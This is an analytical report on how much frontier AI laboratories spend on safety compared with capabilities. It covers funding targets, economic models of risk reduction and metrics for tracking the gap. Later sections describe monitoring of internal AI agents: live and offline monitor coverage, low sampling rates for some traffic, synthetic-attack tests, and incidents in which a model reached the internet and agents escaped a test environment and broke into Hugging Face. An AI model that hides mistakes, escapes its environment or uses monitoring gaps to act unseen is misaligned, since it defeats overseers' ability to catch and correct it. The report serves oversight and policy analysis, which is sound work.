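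People also have to check the results, and checking can use up most of the time saved. For example, two projects might each need 100 hours of human work. In the capability project, an agent can do 90 of those hours ten times as fast, so the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours. In the safety project, people must spend 40 hours judging the results, and the agent does the other 60 ten times as fast, so the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours. Capability research becomes about 5.3 times as fast and safety research about 2.2 times as fast. The gap in results would widen even though AI helped both teams and neither budget changed.

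Human checking is especially hard to reduce when an AI model is studying models like itself. If a model has learned to hide mistakes, it may also hide them when reporting on whether other models do this. A safety team could ask a different model to check the report, but models trained in similar ways might have the same fault.

A convincing test would give AI agents a safety problem with no obvious way to score answers, then have researchers who hadn't set the problem try the agents' method on new models. If the method still worked, and checking it took the researchers much less time than inventing it would have, AI could close part of the gap. Success on one problem with a clear score would show much less, because AI was already known to do well on such problems.

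### Telling a harmful gap from a harmless one

The same ratio of capabilities investment to safety investment can occur whether or not the gap weakens safety, so it is more useful to look at how a little more or less funding would change safety work and whether that work is ready when it is needed.

| What to observe | Sign of a harmful gap | Sign of a harmless gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams' requests for chips and staff | Managers refuse requests for promising projects | Teams get what they ask for, or leave some of it unused |
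| Results of extra funding | New projects find dangers or fixes about as often as earlier ones | New projects mostly repeat known results |
| Tests of new models | A laboratory starts using a model before adequate tests exist | Tests are ready, and still separate safer models from more dangerous ones |
| Warning thresholds | Outsiders find that a model may have crossed one unnoticed | The laboratory notices and responds before the model crosses it |
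| Causes of incidents | Research that somebody had proposed would have prevented them | People ignored safeguards that they already had |
| Response to faster progress | Safety results fall further behind | Safety results speed up as well |

Some evidence suggests that the gap is weakening safety. One of OpenAI's former safety leaders said his team had struggled to get compute. METR thinks that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early-warning threshold before the company recognised it, and METR's own task suite has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. However, METR judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low. The evidence is more persuasive for evaluation than for safety research as a whole, and it comes from only a few organisations.

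The Indian Express mentions several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, but too little safety research may not explain all of them. More evaluation research might have helped if an agent escaped in a way that nobody had thought to test for, but if it escaped because an engineer left a network connection open, the laboratory needed better procedures.

The sharp rise in philanthropic funding is a better test because it quickly changes one side of the comparison. If laboratories and evaluators produce noticeably more useful tests and safeguards over the next two or three years, a lack of money was probably holding them back. If the results barely change while grants go unspent, the constraint was more likely a shortage of people or access, and more spending would narrow the measured gap without making AI much safer.

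## Working out how much safety research would be enough

One way to decide how much safety research laboratories should do is to set a fixed share of budgets or compute. Another is to estimate how much people would pay to lower their risk of dying. A third is to model how a laboratory should divide the chips it already has. The targets are hard to compare directly because some are shares of R&D budgets, while others are shares of national income or compute.

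### A third of R&D budgets

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, a share it describes as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

They argue that companies can make models more capable by training bigger ones with more computing power, but that this won't solve problems such as supervising a system that gives false but convincing answers. Those problems need dedicated research. Few people have worked on many of them, so more research could make real progress. They also argue that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

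These are good reasons for a large increase but not for one third in particular, and Bengio and colleagues give no calculation that favours a third over a fifth or a half. A third is also only loosely "comparable" to capability funding. If the rest of the R&D budget goes to capability work, it gets twice as much as safety, and equal funding would require half the budget for each.

The one-third target also covers more than safety research as this report defines it, including reducing bias, reflecting the values of different populations and defending against influence campaigns that use AI. The invented laboratory from the earlier sections has an R&D budget of $2 billion, so a third is $667 million. Under the middle definition, it spends $120 million on safety and would have to spend 5.6 times as much to meet the target. Under the broad definition, it already spends $320 million of its R&D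 budget and would only have to roughly double that, so a company that wanted to meet the target cheaply would choose the broad definition.

The source of the money also matters. Under the middle definition, if the laboratory keeps its R&D budget at $2 billion, it has to cut capability spending by 29%, from $1.88 billion to $1.33 billion, to meet the target. If it adds new money and leaves capability spending alone, it has to raise safety spending to $940 million. Only the first option is likely to slow capability research.

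Reaching a third quickly would be difficult. A third of the frontier laboratories' estimated R&D spending in 2025 is roughly $6 billion to $19 billion, or at least $3 million for each of the 1,400 to 1,900 people who work on AI safety. They could spend much of it on chips, but there would be too few researchers. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments could also offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something that nobody has made yet. Both pay for results, so a government wouldn't have to find enough good projects in advance.

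The target's main weakness is that it depends on the capability budget instead of the danger. If a laboratory doubled its R&D budget to catch up with a competitor's existing model, its safety target would double too, although the danger might barely increase. If the laboratory found a cheap way to train a much more dangerous model, the target could stay the same. However, the rule is easy to state, and an outsider who knows the definition needs only two numbers to check it.

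### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) tentatively proposes American regulations, including minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. According to Gan, the proposals also include limits on which models a company may use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk.

The purpose is to control when AI systems above a given level of capability appear, mainly to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The minimum shares help by limiting what is left:

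largest capability share = 100% − minimum safety share − minimum customer share

Suppose a regulator requires laboratories to use at least a hypothetical 15% of their compute for safety and 55% for customers. A laboratory that now uses 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers would have to cut capability research to 30%. Only half of those 20 percentage points would go to safety, and the rest would go to customers. Much of the benefit would therefore have to come from slower capability research, so the right minimum for safety depends partly on how much the regulator wants to slow it.

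Such a rule needs a reliable way to tell safety research from capability research. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project accepts that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. The customer minimum also works only if customers can use the extra compute. If they can't, some chips will sit idle, and a company would have a strong reason to label its own research as customer use.

Besides these proposals, the group wants the United States and China to temporarily pause frontier research together, according to Semafor's *View*. A minimum share that makes sense under such an agreement might be too low, or too costly, for one country acting alone.

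The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional rule instead of a permanent share. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that research to serving customers, developing applications or making automated research safer. This avoids setting aside chips for a danger that may not exist yet. But the rule depends on somebody noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed, and METR's review of Anthropic suggests that a company may fail to notice.

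### The price of a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asks what people would pay to avoid the danger. A share of a budget, by contrast, has no direct connection to the size of the danger. Jones considers two ways AI could kill everyone. Someone could use it to design an extremely lethal virus, or a very capable AI could wipe people out itself, perhaps without malice.

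American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. The figure measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

The same reasoning gives a limit on what it is worth spending per person to reduce AI risk:

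worthwhile spending = value of a life × risk of death × fraction of the risk removed

If the risk is 1% and spending removes all of it, the limit is $10 million × 1% × 100%, or $100,000. That is more than a year of American economic output (GDP) per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 5% of GDP. Jones therefore says that 5% a year could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

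Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The Covid comparison supports much less spending than valuing a life at $10 million does. If 4% of GDP was the right price for a 0.3% risk, a 1% risk would justify about 13% of one year's GDP, or 0.7% a year over 20 years. The two estimates needn't agree, because the restrictions removed only part of the risk and older people faced most of it. But the result depends heavily on whether the value of a life comes from policymakers' usual figure or from what a country gave up during Covid.

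In most of the cases Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if the welfare of future generations counted for nothing. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion, or about five times the higher estimate of what the frontier laboratories spent on R&D in 2025. Safety researchers couldn't use that much money in the next few years. The figure makes more sense as a limit on all the costs worth bearing, which could include the cost of delaying a profitable model. Jones's Covid figure also consists of lost output, not research grants.

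DT Next reports that the question at first seemed to Jones "too open-ended" for standard economics, and he told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. He doesn't settle who should pay either, though Gan notes that he asks on the paper's last page whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund safety research.

### When spending barely reduces the risk

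The 5% figure assumes that spending removes the whole risk. If it removes half, the limit falls to 2.5% of GDP a year, and if it removes a hundredth, to 0.05%.

These are break-even amounts, at which the total benefit equals the total cost. The best amount is lower, because the last dollar usually does less good than the first. A simple model, much cruder than Jones's, shows how much lower. Suppose that some fraction of the risk is removable, and that each extra 1% of GDP a year removes about 63% of whatever removable risk is left. Spending should then rise until one more dollar buys exactly one dollar of benefit:

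best spending, as % of GDP = ln(value of removing the whole risk × removable fraction)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Removing the whole risk is worth 5% of GDP a year if the risk is 1%, and 25% if the risk is 5%. The formula uses these values as 5 and 25. If the result is negative, the best amount is zero.

| Removable fraction of the risk | Best yearly spending if the risk is 1% | Best yearly spending if the risk is 5% |
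| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 1.6% of GDP | 3.2% of GDP |
| Half | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| A quarter | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| A tenth | 0 | 0.9% |
| A fiftieth | 0 | 0 |

If the risk is 1%, lowering the fraction of it that research can remove from a half to a quarter cuts the best amount to spend by about three quarters. If research can remove only a fifth of the risk, the first dollar brings just one dollar of benefit, so there is no reason to spend anything. With a larger risk, the best amount still falls to zero, but at a smaller fraction.

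Jones's published results are less sensitive to changes in assumptions. An investment newsletter's summary, *preventing the terminator scenario*, gives his answer as 5.9% of GDP a year if spending can cut the risk by 20% instead of half, and 8.3% if the risk itself is half as large as in his main case. Those figures come from a fuller model with different assumptions, but its answer must also fall to zero if spending does not reduce the risk.

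Whether the best amount falls to zero also depends on how much good the initial spending does. Suppose only a fifth of a 1% risk can be removed, but the first 0.1% of GDP does as much good as 1% does in the table. The best amount is then about 0.2% of GDP instead of zero. A few cheap and effective projects can therefore justify some spending even if most of the risk can't be removed.

This makes the method more useful for justifying a modest budget than for setting a large one. Removing a 1% risk to Americans is worth about $1.5 trillion a year at the 5% figure. Spending $1.5 billion a year, towards the low end of estimates for the whole field in 2025, would therefore break even if it removed a thousandth of that risk. It is easy to believe that current research does that much, but much harder to know whether a further $100 billion a year would remove another fifteenth of the risk, as it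 would need to do to break even.

### Counting other people

Jones's main calculation assumes that people pay only to protect their own lives. A later extension of his model adds modest altruism, so people can spend their income on themselves, on AI safety or on saving strangers' lives. It uses the part of foreign aid that saves lives as evidence of how much countries value strangers.

AI safety then becomes more attractive because it would protect about 8 billion people at once. The extension raises the estimate from a selfish lower bound of 1.8% of GDP to 4%. Foreign aid is an uncertain guide to countries' generosity because governments also give it for diplomatic reasons. The calibration also relies on programmes that survived recent budget cuts, which may make countries look more generous than they now are.

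Altruism can justify spending on less effective safety research, but not on research that removes none of the risk. In the simple model above, doubling the value of removing a 1% risk lowers the break-even point from removing a fifth of the risk to removing a tenth.

The newsletter reports that counting the lives of children and grandchildren raises Jones's figure to 29.5% of GDP a year. Longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to effects on the far future, can demand even more. Shulman and Thornley note that one prominent case for it implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe, and they argue that no democratic government can use this as a guide. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on catastrophic risks. The selfish calculation is therefore more useful for setting policy, even for someone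 who cares a great deal about the future.

### Dividing a laboratory's compute

National income is too broad a base for deciding how many chips a safety team should get. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* starts instead with the chips a laboratory already has. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote the preprint alone, using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan reports checking all the output, but other economists should repeat the work before anyone relies on it.

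In the baseline, as in Gan's model of competing laboratories, a laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety research, and the chance of catastrophe, meaning loss of control of the AI, is 75% over 18 months. The other 45% of compute serves customers, and the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months.

Capability advances at this pace:

pace = research ability of the current model × √(capability share × total compute)

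The model's research ability increases tenfold over the 18 months, because better models speed up research. Research pace varies with the square root of compute, so a small percentage cut in compute slows research by about half that percentage. A laboratory that halves the share of compute it uses for capabilities works at about 71% of its former pace and finishes after 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in total compute, the delay would be about 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

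Nobody knows the true elasticity, but it is plausibly below one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. American laboratories that gave up a large share of their compute would therefore lose less ground than people might expect.

In the model, by contrast, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, so early results are worth more than late ones. Extra safety compute has the same diminishing returns as in the model of competing laboratories.

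### Moving five points to safety

Moving five percentage points of compute from capability research to safety doubles the safety share, but as the last section explained, it speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth and slows capability research by about 5%. The laboratory then finishes roughly 18 days late. Gan doesn't report how this move affects risk, but putting the new shares into the paper's equations gives a fall from 75% to about 63%.

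The laboratory could instead take the five points from customers. This would cause no delays, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 65%. Taking them from capability research would reduce the risk slightly more, because the resulting delay would give safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive.

Customers get less service straight away if they give up compute, and wait longer for better models if capability research gives it up instead. In that case they may also wait longer for more compute, because the laboratory no longer needs its capability share once that research is finished. If customers can use those chips, their share of compute rises from 45% to 95%, so each day of delay is a day without much better service. If they can't, finishing sooner gives them only the better model.

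Gan measures both losses in service value, which rises with the square root of the compute that customers use. The table shows the losses from the five-point move, calculated with the paper's equations. Each is a percentage of the total service value that customers would otherwise have received during the 18 months.

| Who gives up five points | Chance of catastrophe | Loss if customers can't use the freed chips | Loss if customers can use all of them |
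| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 63% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Customers | 65% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

If customers can't use the freed chips, capability research is the better source of compute, because the loss is almost the same and the risk falls further. If they can use all of them, customers lose nearly twice as much when the compute comes from capability research, and the extra reduction in risk is small, so having customers give up the five points is the better option.

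For a larger safety programme, one that reduces customers' services by 11.5%, Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5%. If customers could use less than that share of the laboratory's compute after capability research finishes, drawing on that research sacrifices less than drawing on customers' services.

The result depends on how compute is divided at the start. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking safety compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use. Gan compares this threshold with the 73% or more of Anthropic's compute spending that didn't serve paying customers in early 2026, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. That is reasonable, but the 73% also covers uses other than research, so research's share could be below 64%.

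The way Gan values customer services matters even more. If their value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the break-even customer share rises from 63.5% to 240%. Since the share can't exceed 100%, capability research should then always give up some compute. Gan acknowledges that this part of the model is a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

Taking compute from capability research might let a rival overtake. Gan limits the delay to 12 months because the AI Futures Project judges that a rival needs about a year to catch up. ChinaTalk puts Chinese laboratories only six or seven months behind. That wouldn't change Gan's main answers, because none of the best plans delays progress by more than five and a half months under either assumption about the freed chips. A shorter lead would matter more if capability research depended more heavily on compute.

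### From 75% to 51%

Gan's largest headline reduction comes from doing safety work earlier. Safety research gets more than a third of all compute at first, then falls back to 5% by the midpoint of capability development. Capability research keeps its 50%, and customers give up 11.5% of their services over the period. Customers lose less when compute is moved to safety early, because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips to give up, and what the laboratory learns early makes every later stage safer.

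This plan lowers an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. Spreading the same cost evenly, with a constant safety share of about 15%, lowers the 75% chance only to 58%.

These falls follow from the assumptions and are not evidence about real laboratories. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, again using a judgement from the AI Futures Project. If a year of safety work could reduce the risk that much, more safety compute would naturally reduce it a lot too.

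Gan also tests more pessimistic assumptions. In one case, safety research is much less productive, its results carry over only partly to stronger models, and it also speeds up capability research. If the laboratory then gives safety about 15% of its compute, it sacrifices about as much as in the optimistic case, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 98.6% to 98.1%.

Even the optimistic case doesn't identify a share that is enough. Gan looks for the lowest risk of catastrophe that the laboratory can reach while keeping customers' loss of service within a chosen limit. When customers can give up three times as much service, similar plans lower the risk from 75% to 36%. When they can give up 69% of their services and capability research can also slow down, the lowest risk in the tested plans is between 14% and 21%, depending on whether customers can use the freed chips. Somebody still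 has to decide how much service is worth giving up, and whether even a 14% chance of catastrophe is acceptable at all.

### The unknown behind each target

Each method turns on something that nobody has measured well, and changing that input can change the answer completely.

| Method | Unknown with the most influence | Answer under one view | Answer under another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A third of R&D budgets | What counts as safety work | The invented laboratory doubles its spending | It spends 5.6 times as much |
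| Minimum compute shares | How much slowing the danger calls for | A small safety minimum is enough if research can continue at nearly full speed | Customers and safety together need most of the compute |
| Willingness to pay, with a 1% risk | How much of the risk spending can remove | 0.9% of GDP a year if half is removable | Nothing if a fifth or less is removable |
| Dividing fixed compute | How much danger safety research removes | Risk falls from 75% to 58% with about 15% for safety | Risk falls from 98.6% to 98.1% with about the same share |

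A regulator can settle what counts as safety work by defining it. The other unknowns need evidence, most usefully about how much danger an extra unit of safety research removes. Jones and Gan both have to assume this figure, and the case for spending a third of R&D budgets on safety also rests on a belief that more research would achieve a good deal.

Researchers can't measure how spending affects the chance of human extinction, but they could measure how it affects the number of faults found in a model. A funder might plant 100 hidden faults in a model and give separate teams different budgets to find them. If teams with $1 million found 40 on average and teams with $2 million found 55, doubling the budget would have cut the number of missed faults by a quarter, from 60 to 45. If the teams with $2 million found only 41, they would probably be short of ideas or access rather than money, and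 no spending target would fix that.

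## Tracking the gap over time

Checking progress towards any target a laboratory or regulator chooses requires figures from several years that measure the same thing, and figures from different sources rarely do. *The AI Doc*, a film cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, puts the number of people working on artificial general intelligence at more than 20,000 and the number focused on AI safety at fewer than 200, a ratio of over 100 to 1. Glass.ai's count of staff at four laboratories gives about 28 to 1. Plotting both on one graph could make the gap appear to have shrunk by almost three quarters, although most of the difference probably comes from who did the counting and what they counted as safety.

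### Rules for a comparable series

A company that tracks the gap should keep the same written definition of safety work from year to year, and the definition should state whether hard cases such as instruction training count. The company should also measure safety work against the same total each year, such as all R&D compute. It should choose its reporting dates in advance and publish on those dates even after a bad quarter.

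There can be good reasons to change a definition, but readers have to know about the change. Anthropic rewrote two of its risk thresholds between reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. A reader who checked only whether the models met the threshold would miss that it had changed.

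When a rule for counting safety work changes, the company should relabel its old records under the new rule. If it can't, it can calculate one year both ways and use that year to adjust earlier ones:

old year under new rule ≈ old year's figure × (overlap year under new rule ÷ overlap year under old rule)

Suppose the safety share was 4% in 2026 and 5% in 2027, and a broader definition raises the 2027 figure to 8%. The adjusted figure for 2026 is 4% × 8 ÷ 5, or 6.4%, so the share rose to 8% from about 6.4% rather than from 4%. This assumes that the newly included work made up the same proportion of safety work in both years, so the company should mark the 6.4% as an estimate.

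Outside estimates also need revising when better data arrive. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for 2025, which put revenue at $4.5 billion and the loss before interest, tax and depreciation at $5.2 billion, implying costs of about $9.7 billion. Reuters later reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion, a higher figure partly because it included costs such as depreciation. The same compute bill is 76% of the projected costs but 58% of the reported ones. A graph that used projections for one year and accounts for the next could therefore show a large fall in compute's share when none had occurred.

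Publishing a range instead of a single number shows how uncertain an estimate is. Epoch AI, for example, warns in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its estimates of laboratories' compute are more tentative than its usual data. But the change in a share can be more certain than the share itself. If a company fails to count a quarter of its safety work every year, it will report a rise from 3% to 4.5% when the true share rose from 4% to 6%. Both reported shares are too low, but the 50% increase is right. It would help if companies said which of their errors are likely to repeat every year.

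### Share, level and gap

Suppose safety compute rises from 5 to 20 units while capability compute rises from 50 to 200. Both have quadrupled, so the ratio of capability to safety compute is still 10 to 1, but the gap has grown from 45 units to 180. The table compares this with two other cases that start from the same amounts.

| Safety compute | Capability compute | Safety share | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
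| 5 → 20 | 50 → 200 | 9.1% → 9.1% | 45 → 180 |
| 5 → 10 | 50 → 60 | 9.1% → 14.3% | 45 → 50 |
| 5 → 4 | 50 → 20 | 9.1% → 16.7% | 45 → 16 |

The bottom row has the highest final share and the smallest final gap, but its safety researchers have less compute than they started with. That might be a good result if the laboratory had agreed to slow down, and a bad one if it had run short of money. Readers need both the level, which shows how much compute safety researchers have, and the share, which shows how the laboratory divides its resources. The absolute gap is the least informative measure on its own, because it grows whenever both sides grow at the same rate.

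Growth rates show where the ratio is heading:

new ratio = old ratio × capability growth ÷ safety growth

If capability compute doubles every year and safety compute grows by 50% a year, a ratio of 16 to 1 becomes about 38 to 1 after three years, even though safety compute more than triples.

Spending levels should be given in chips and people as well as dollars, because prices and salaries change. If chips become a third cheaper, the same budget buys 50% more of them. If salaries rise by half, $60 million pays for 80 researchers instead of 120.

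### What companies would have to record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how much AI automates AI research and what effects this has. Six of them could help measure the split between safety and capability work.

| Metric | What it could show about the split | What still has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI is getting better at capability research faster than at safety research | Evaluators develop more tests of safety research and of work other than software engineering |
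| Staff surveys | Whether AI helps safety teams as much as capability teams | Companies choose questions and a regular schedule |
| Researchers' use of time | How many hours people spend on oversight | Somebody builds time-tracking software that protects privacy |
| Headcount, seniority and performance | How many researchers each side has | Somebody brings existing data together |
| Distribution of compute | Which R&D activities use the chips | Companies build a system for classifying compute |
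| Capital share | How much of each side's spending goes on compute | Companies calculate and publish it |

None of these metrics directly measures the share of resources going to safety. Chan and colleagues want data on the distribution of compute mainly as a sign of automation, because AI researchers would use more compute to run models inside the company. A company already classifying its jobs for this purpose could add a safety label with little extra work. The capital share is relevant to the split only if the company calculates it separately for safety and capability teams.

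Surveys are cheap to run, but their results are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood guesses that about fivefold would be enough, if the gain means that people do their work that much faster. Surveys are more useful for comparing teams that answer the same questions, since the teams probably exaggerate in similar ways.

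The other proposals concern oversight more than spending. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. To track it, a company could measure how often AI-produced work turns out to be defective, and group the results by how closely people had checked it. Suppose 1% of closely checked work is defective, compared with 5% of lightly checked work. If the rate for lightly checked work rises to 8% a year later and the other rate stays the same, light checking is no longer catching as much. This could happen even if the company doubled its oversight budget that year.

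Companies could also tell an AI to sabotage research in a controlled copy of their systems and count how often their monitors catch it. They could count real sabotage attempts and list what AI systems may do without human approval. Some of this information would be sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the distribution of compute and the capital share to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Totals hide little if only two companies take part, because each can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

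CSET divides its indicators into measures of AI's broad capabilities, benchmarks for AI research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. The signs inside companies are the most relevant to the split between capabilities and oversight investment, but they are the hardest for outsiders to see. CSET also warns that better data may not settle the debate, because people with different assumptions about AI research can interpret the same trend differently.

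Combining the two sets of proposals can produce misleading figures because they define AI R&D differently. CSET defines it as work that improves AI capabilities, whereas Chan and colleagues also include safety and security research. If a laboratory uses 20 units of compute for safety and 80 for capabilities, safety is 20% of AI R&D under the wider definition, but dividing the same 20 units by CSET's total of 80 would give 25%.

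### Counting people when AI leads the research

Headcounts become less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls AI "leading" the work.

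Mint reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic's headcount excludes the roughly 30,000 agents the company runs at a time.

Agents can greatly change what one employee produces, though an agent isn't equivalent to an employee. At CSET's workshop in July 2025, someone from a frontier laboratory described using AI tools to make around a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone.

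The invented laboratory from the earlier sections has 880 capability researchers and 120 safety researchers, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If AI made its capability researchers four times as productive and its safety researchers twice as productive, the laboratory would get as much capability work as 3,520 unaided researchers could do and as much safety work as 240 could do, a ratio of about 15 to 1. The headcount ratio would still be about 7 to 1. If the laboratory instead replaced half its capability researchers with agents that did the same work, the headcount ratio would fall below 4 to 1 and the gap would appear to have narrowed.

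Anthropic's index can't be used to correct these headcounts, because its 26% figure covers all AI R&D and doesn't show how much of the AI-led work was about safety. The figure also depends on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads 26 one-hour tasks and people lead 74 ten-hour tasks, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. Redwood Research similarly points out that AI can easily produce large amounts of low-value code, so engineers whose code was 90% AI-written might still be less than twice as productive.

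Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A rise from under 1% to 26% is unlikely to be only measurement error, but a later move from 26% to 30% might be.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people's capacity to review it became the constraint. The number of people who can judge AI's work, and the hours they have for it, may then be a better measure of oversight than the total number of researchers. Companies could publish these reviewer figures alongside separate figures for how much of their safety and capability research is automated.

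### What Anthropic's monitoring figures show

Resource figures also need to be reported alongside results, such as the share of agents' actions that a monitor checks. Anthropic reports that an online monitor checks 100% of agents' actions on its most-used internal platform, and that in August the monitor analysed over a billion decisions and blocked at least 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

The offline monitor checks transcripts of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. Further automated review reduces these to about 50, which people then review. Business Today reports that the monitor flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, which implies 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore review about one transcript in every one to two million.

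The offline checks are much less complete than readers might infer from the 100% figure. The personal blog ai.rud.is (2026) lists the sampling rates from Anthropic's August risk report. One monitor reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long reasoning by models in common agent software | Output only | 100% |
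| Long reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text from common agent software reaches the fuller monitor at some point. The 100% figure is for live checks on one platform, so these rates don't contradict it. But a company that reported only that figure would give readers the wrong idea of how thoroughly it checks the rest of its internal traffic.

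Coverage also doesn't measure how much a monitor misses. The 21,000 blocked actions could all have been dangerous, or nearly all harmless. To measure misses, Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts then pass the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 95% of the attacks and the filters keep 60% of those, people see only 57% of the attacks.

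GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field, calling the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood". The most useful addition to Anthropic's figures would be the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, measured with new attacks each time so that the company can't tune its monitors to old ones.

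### How long problems go unseen

The time between a model's first internal use and its first outside evaluation shows how long a company relied on its own judgement. CSET notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. If staff start using a model on 1 March and an outside evaluator gets access on 10 April, the delay is 40 days. Companies need to agree on what counts as first use so that their delays can be compared. A sensible choice is the first day anyone outside the team that trained the model can give it real work. Companies should also report when the evaluator finished, because getting access doesn't by itself uncover any problems.

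The time to review a flagged action is easier to measure. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also tested its improved monitors on a replay of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved the monitors.

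Review times leave out anything the monitors never flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search in which Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer inspection and found, in August, an incident from January. If a company reviews nine incidents within 20 minutes and discovers a tenth after seven months, its median review time is still at most 20 minutes. The company should therefore also publish its longest delay and the number of incidents it found by means other than its usual monitors.

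### Routes to disclosure

Voluntary posts can be detailed and quick, and Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. But a company can stop, or change what it reports, whenever it likes. Publishing may also help competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts this risk in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and publishes the company's record of how well its models predict text. He proposes using this measure, called perplexity, to compare developers.

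Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. It also varies with the data and with how a model splits text into pieces, so two companies' scores may not be comparable. Even a perfect version of the metric would measure capabilities, not the resources that go to safety.

Anthropic could use its annual Public Benefit Report to publish more regularly the share of its resources that goes to safety. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Delaware law requires these companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted that purpose, but it lets the board choose the standards for judging this and doesn't require figures for safety spending, staff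 or compute.

Securities filings are the best source for totals, because independent accountants audit the annual figures and investors can sue over false ones. Listed American companies have to report their R&D expense but don't have to say how much of it goes to safety. Filings can still contain useful facts about safety, though these can't always be added to a time series. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

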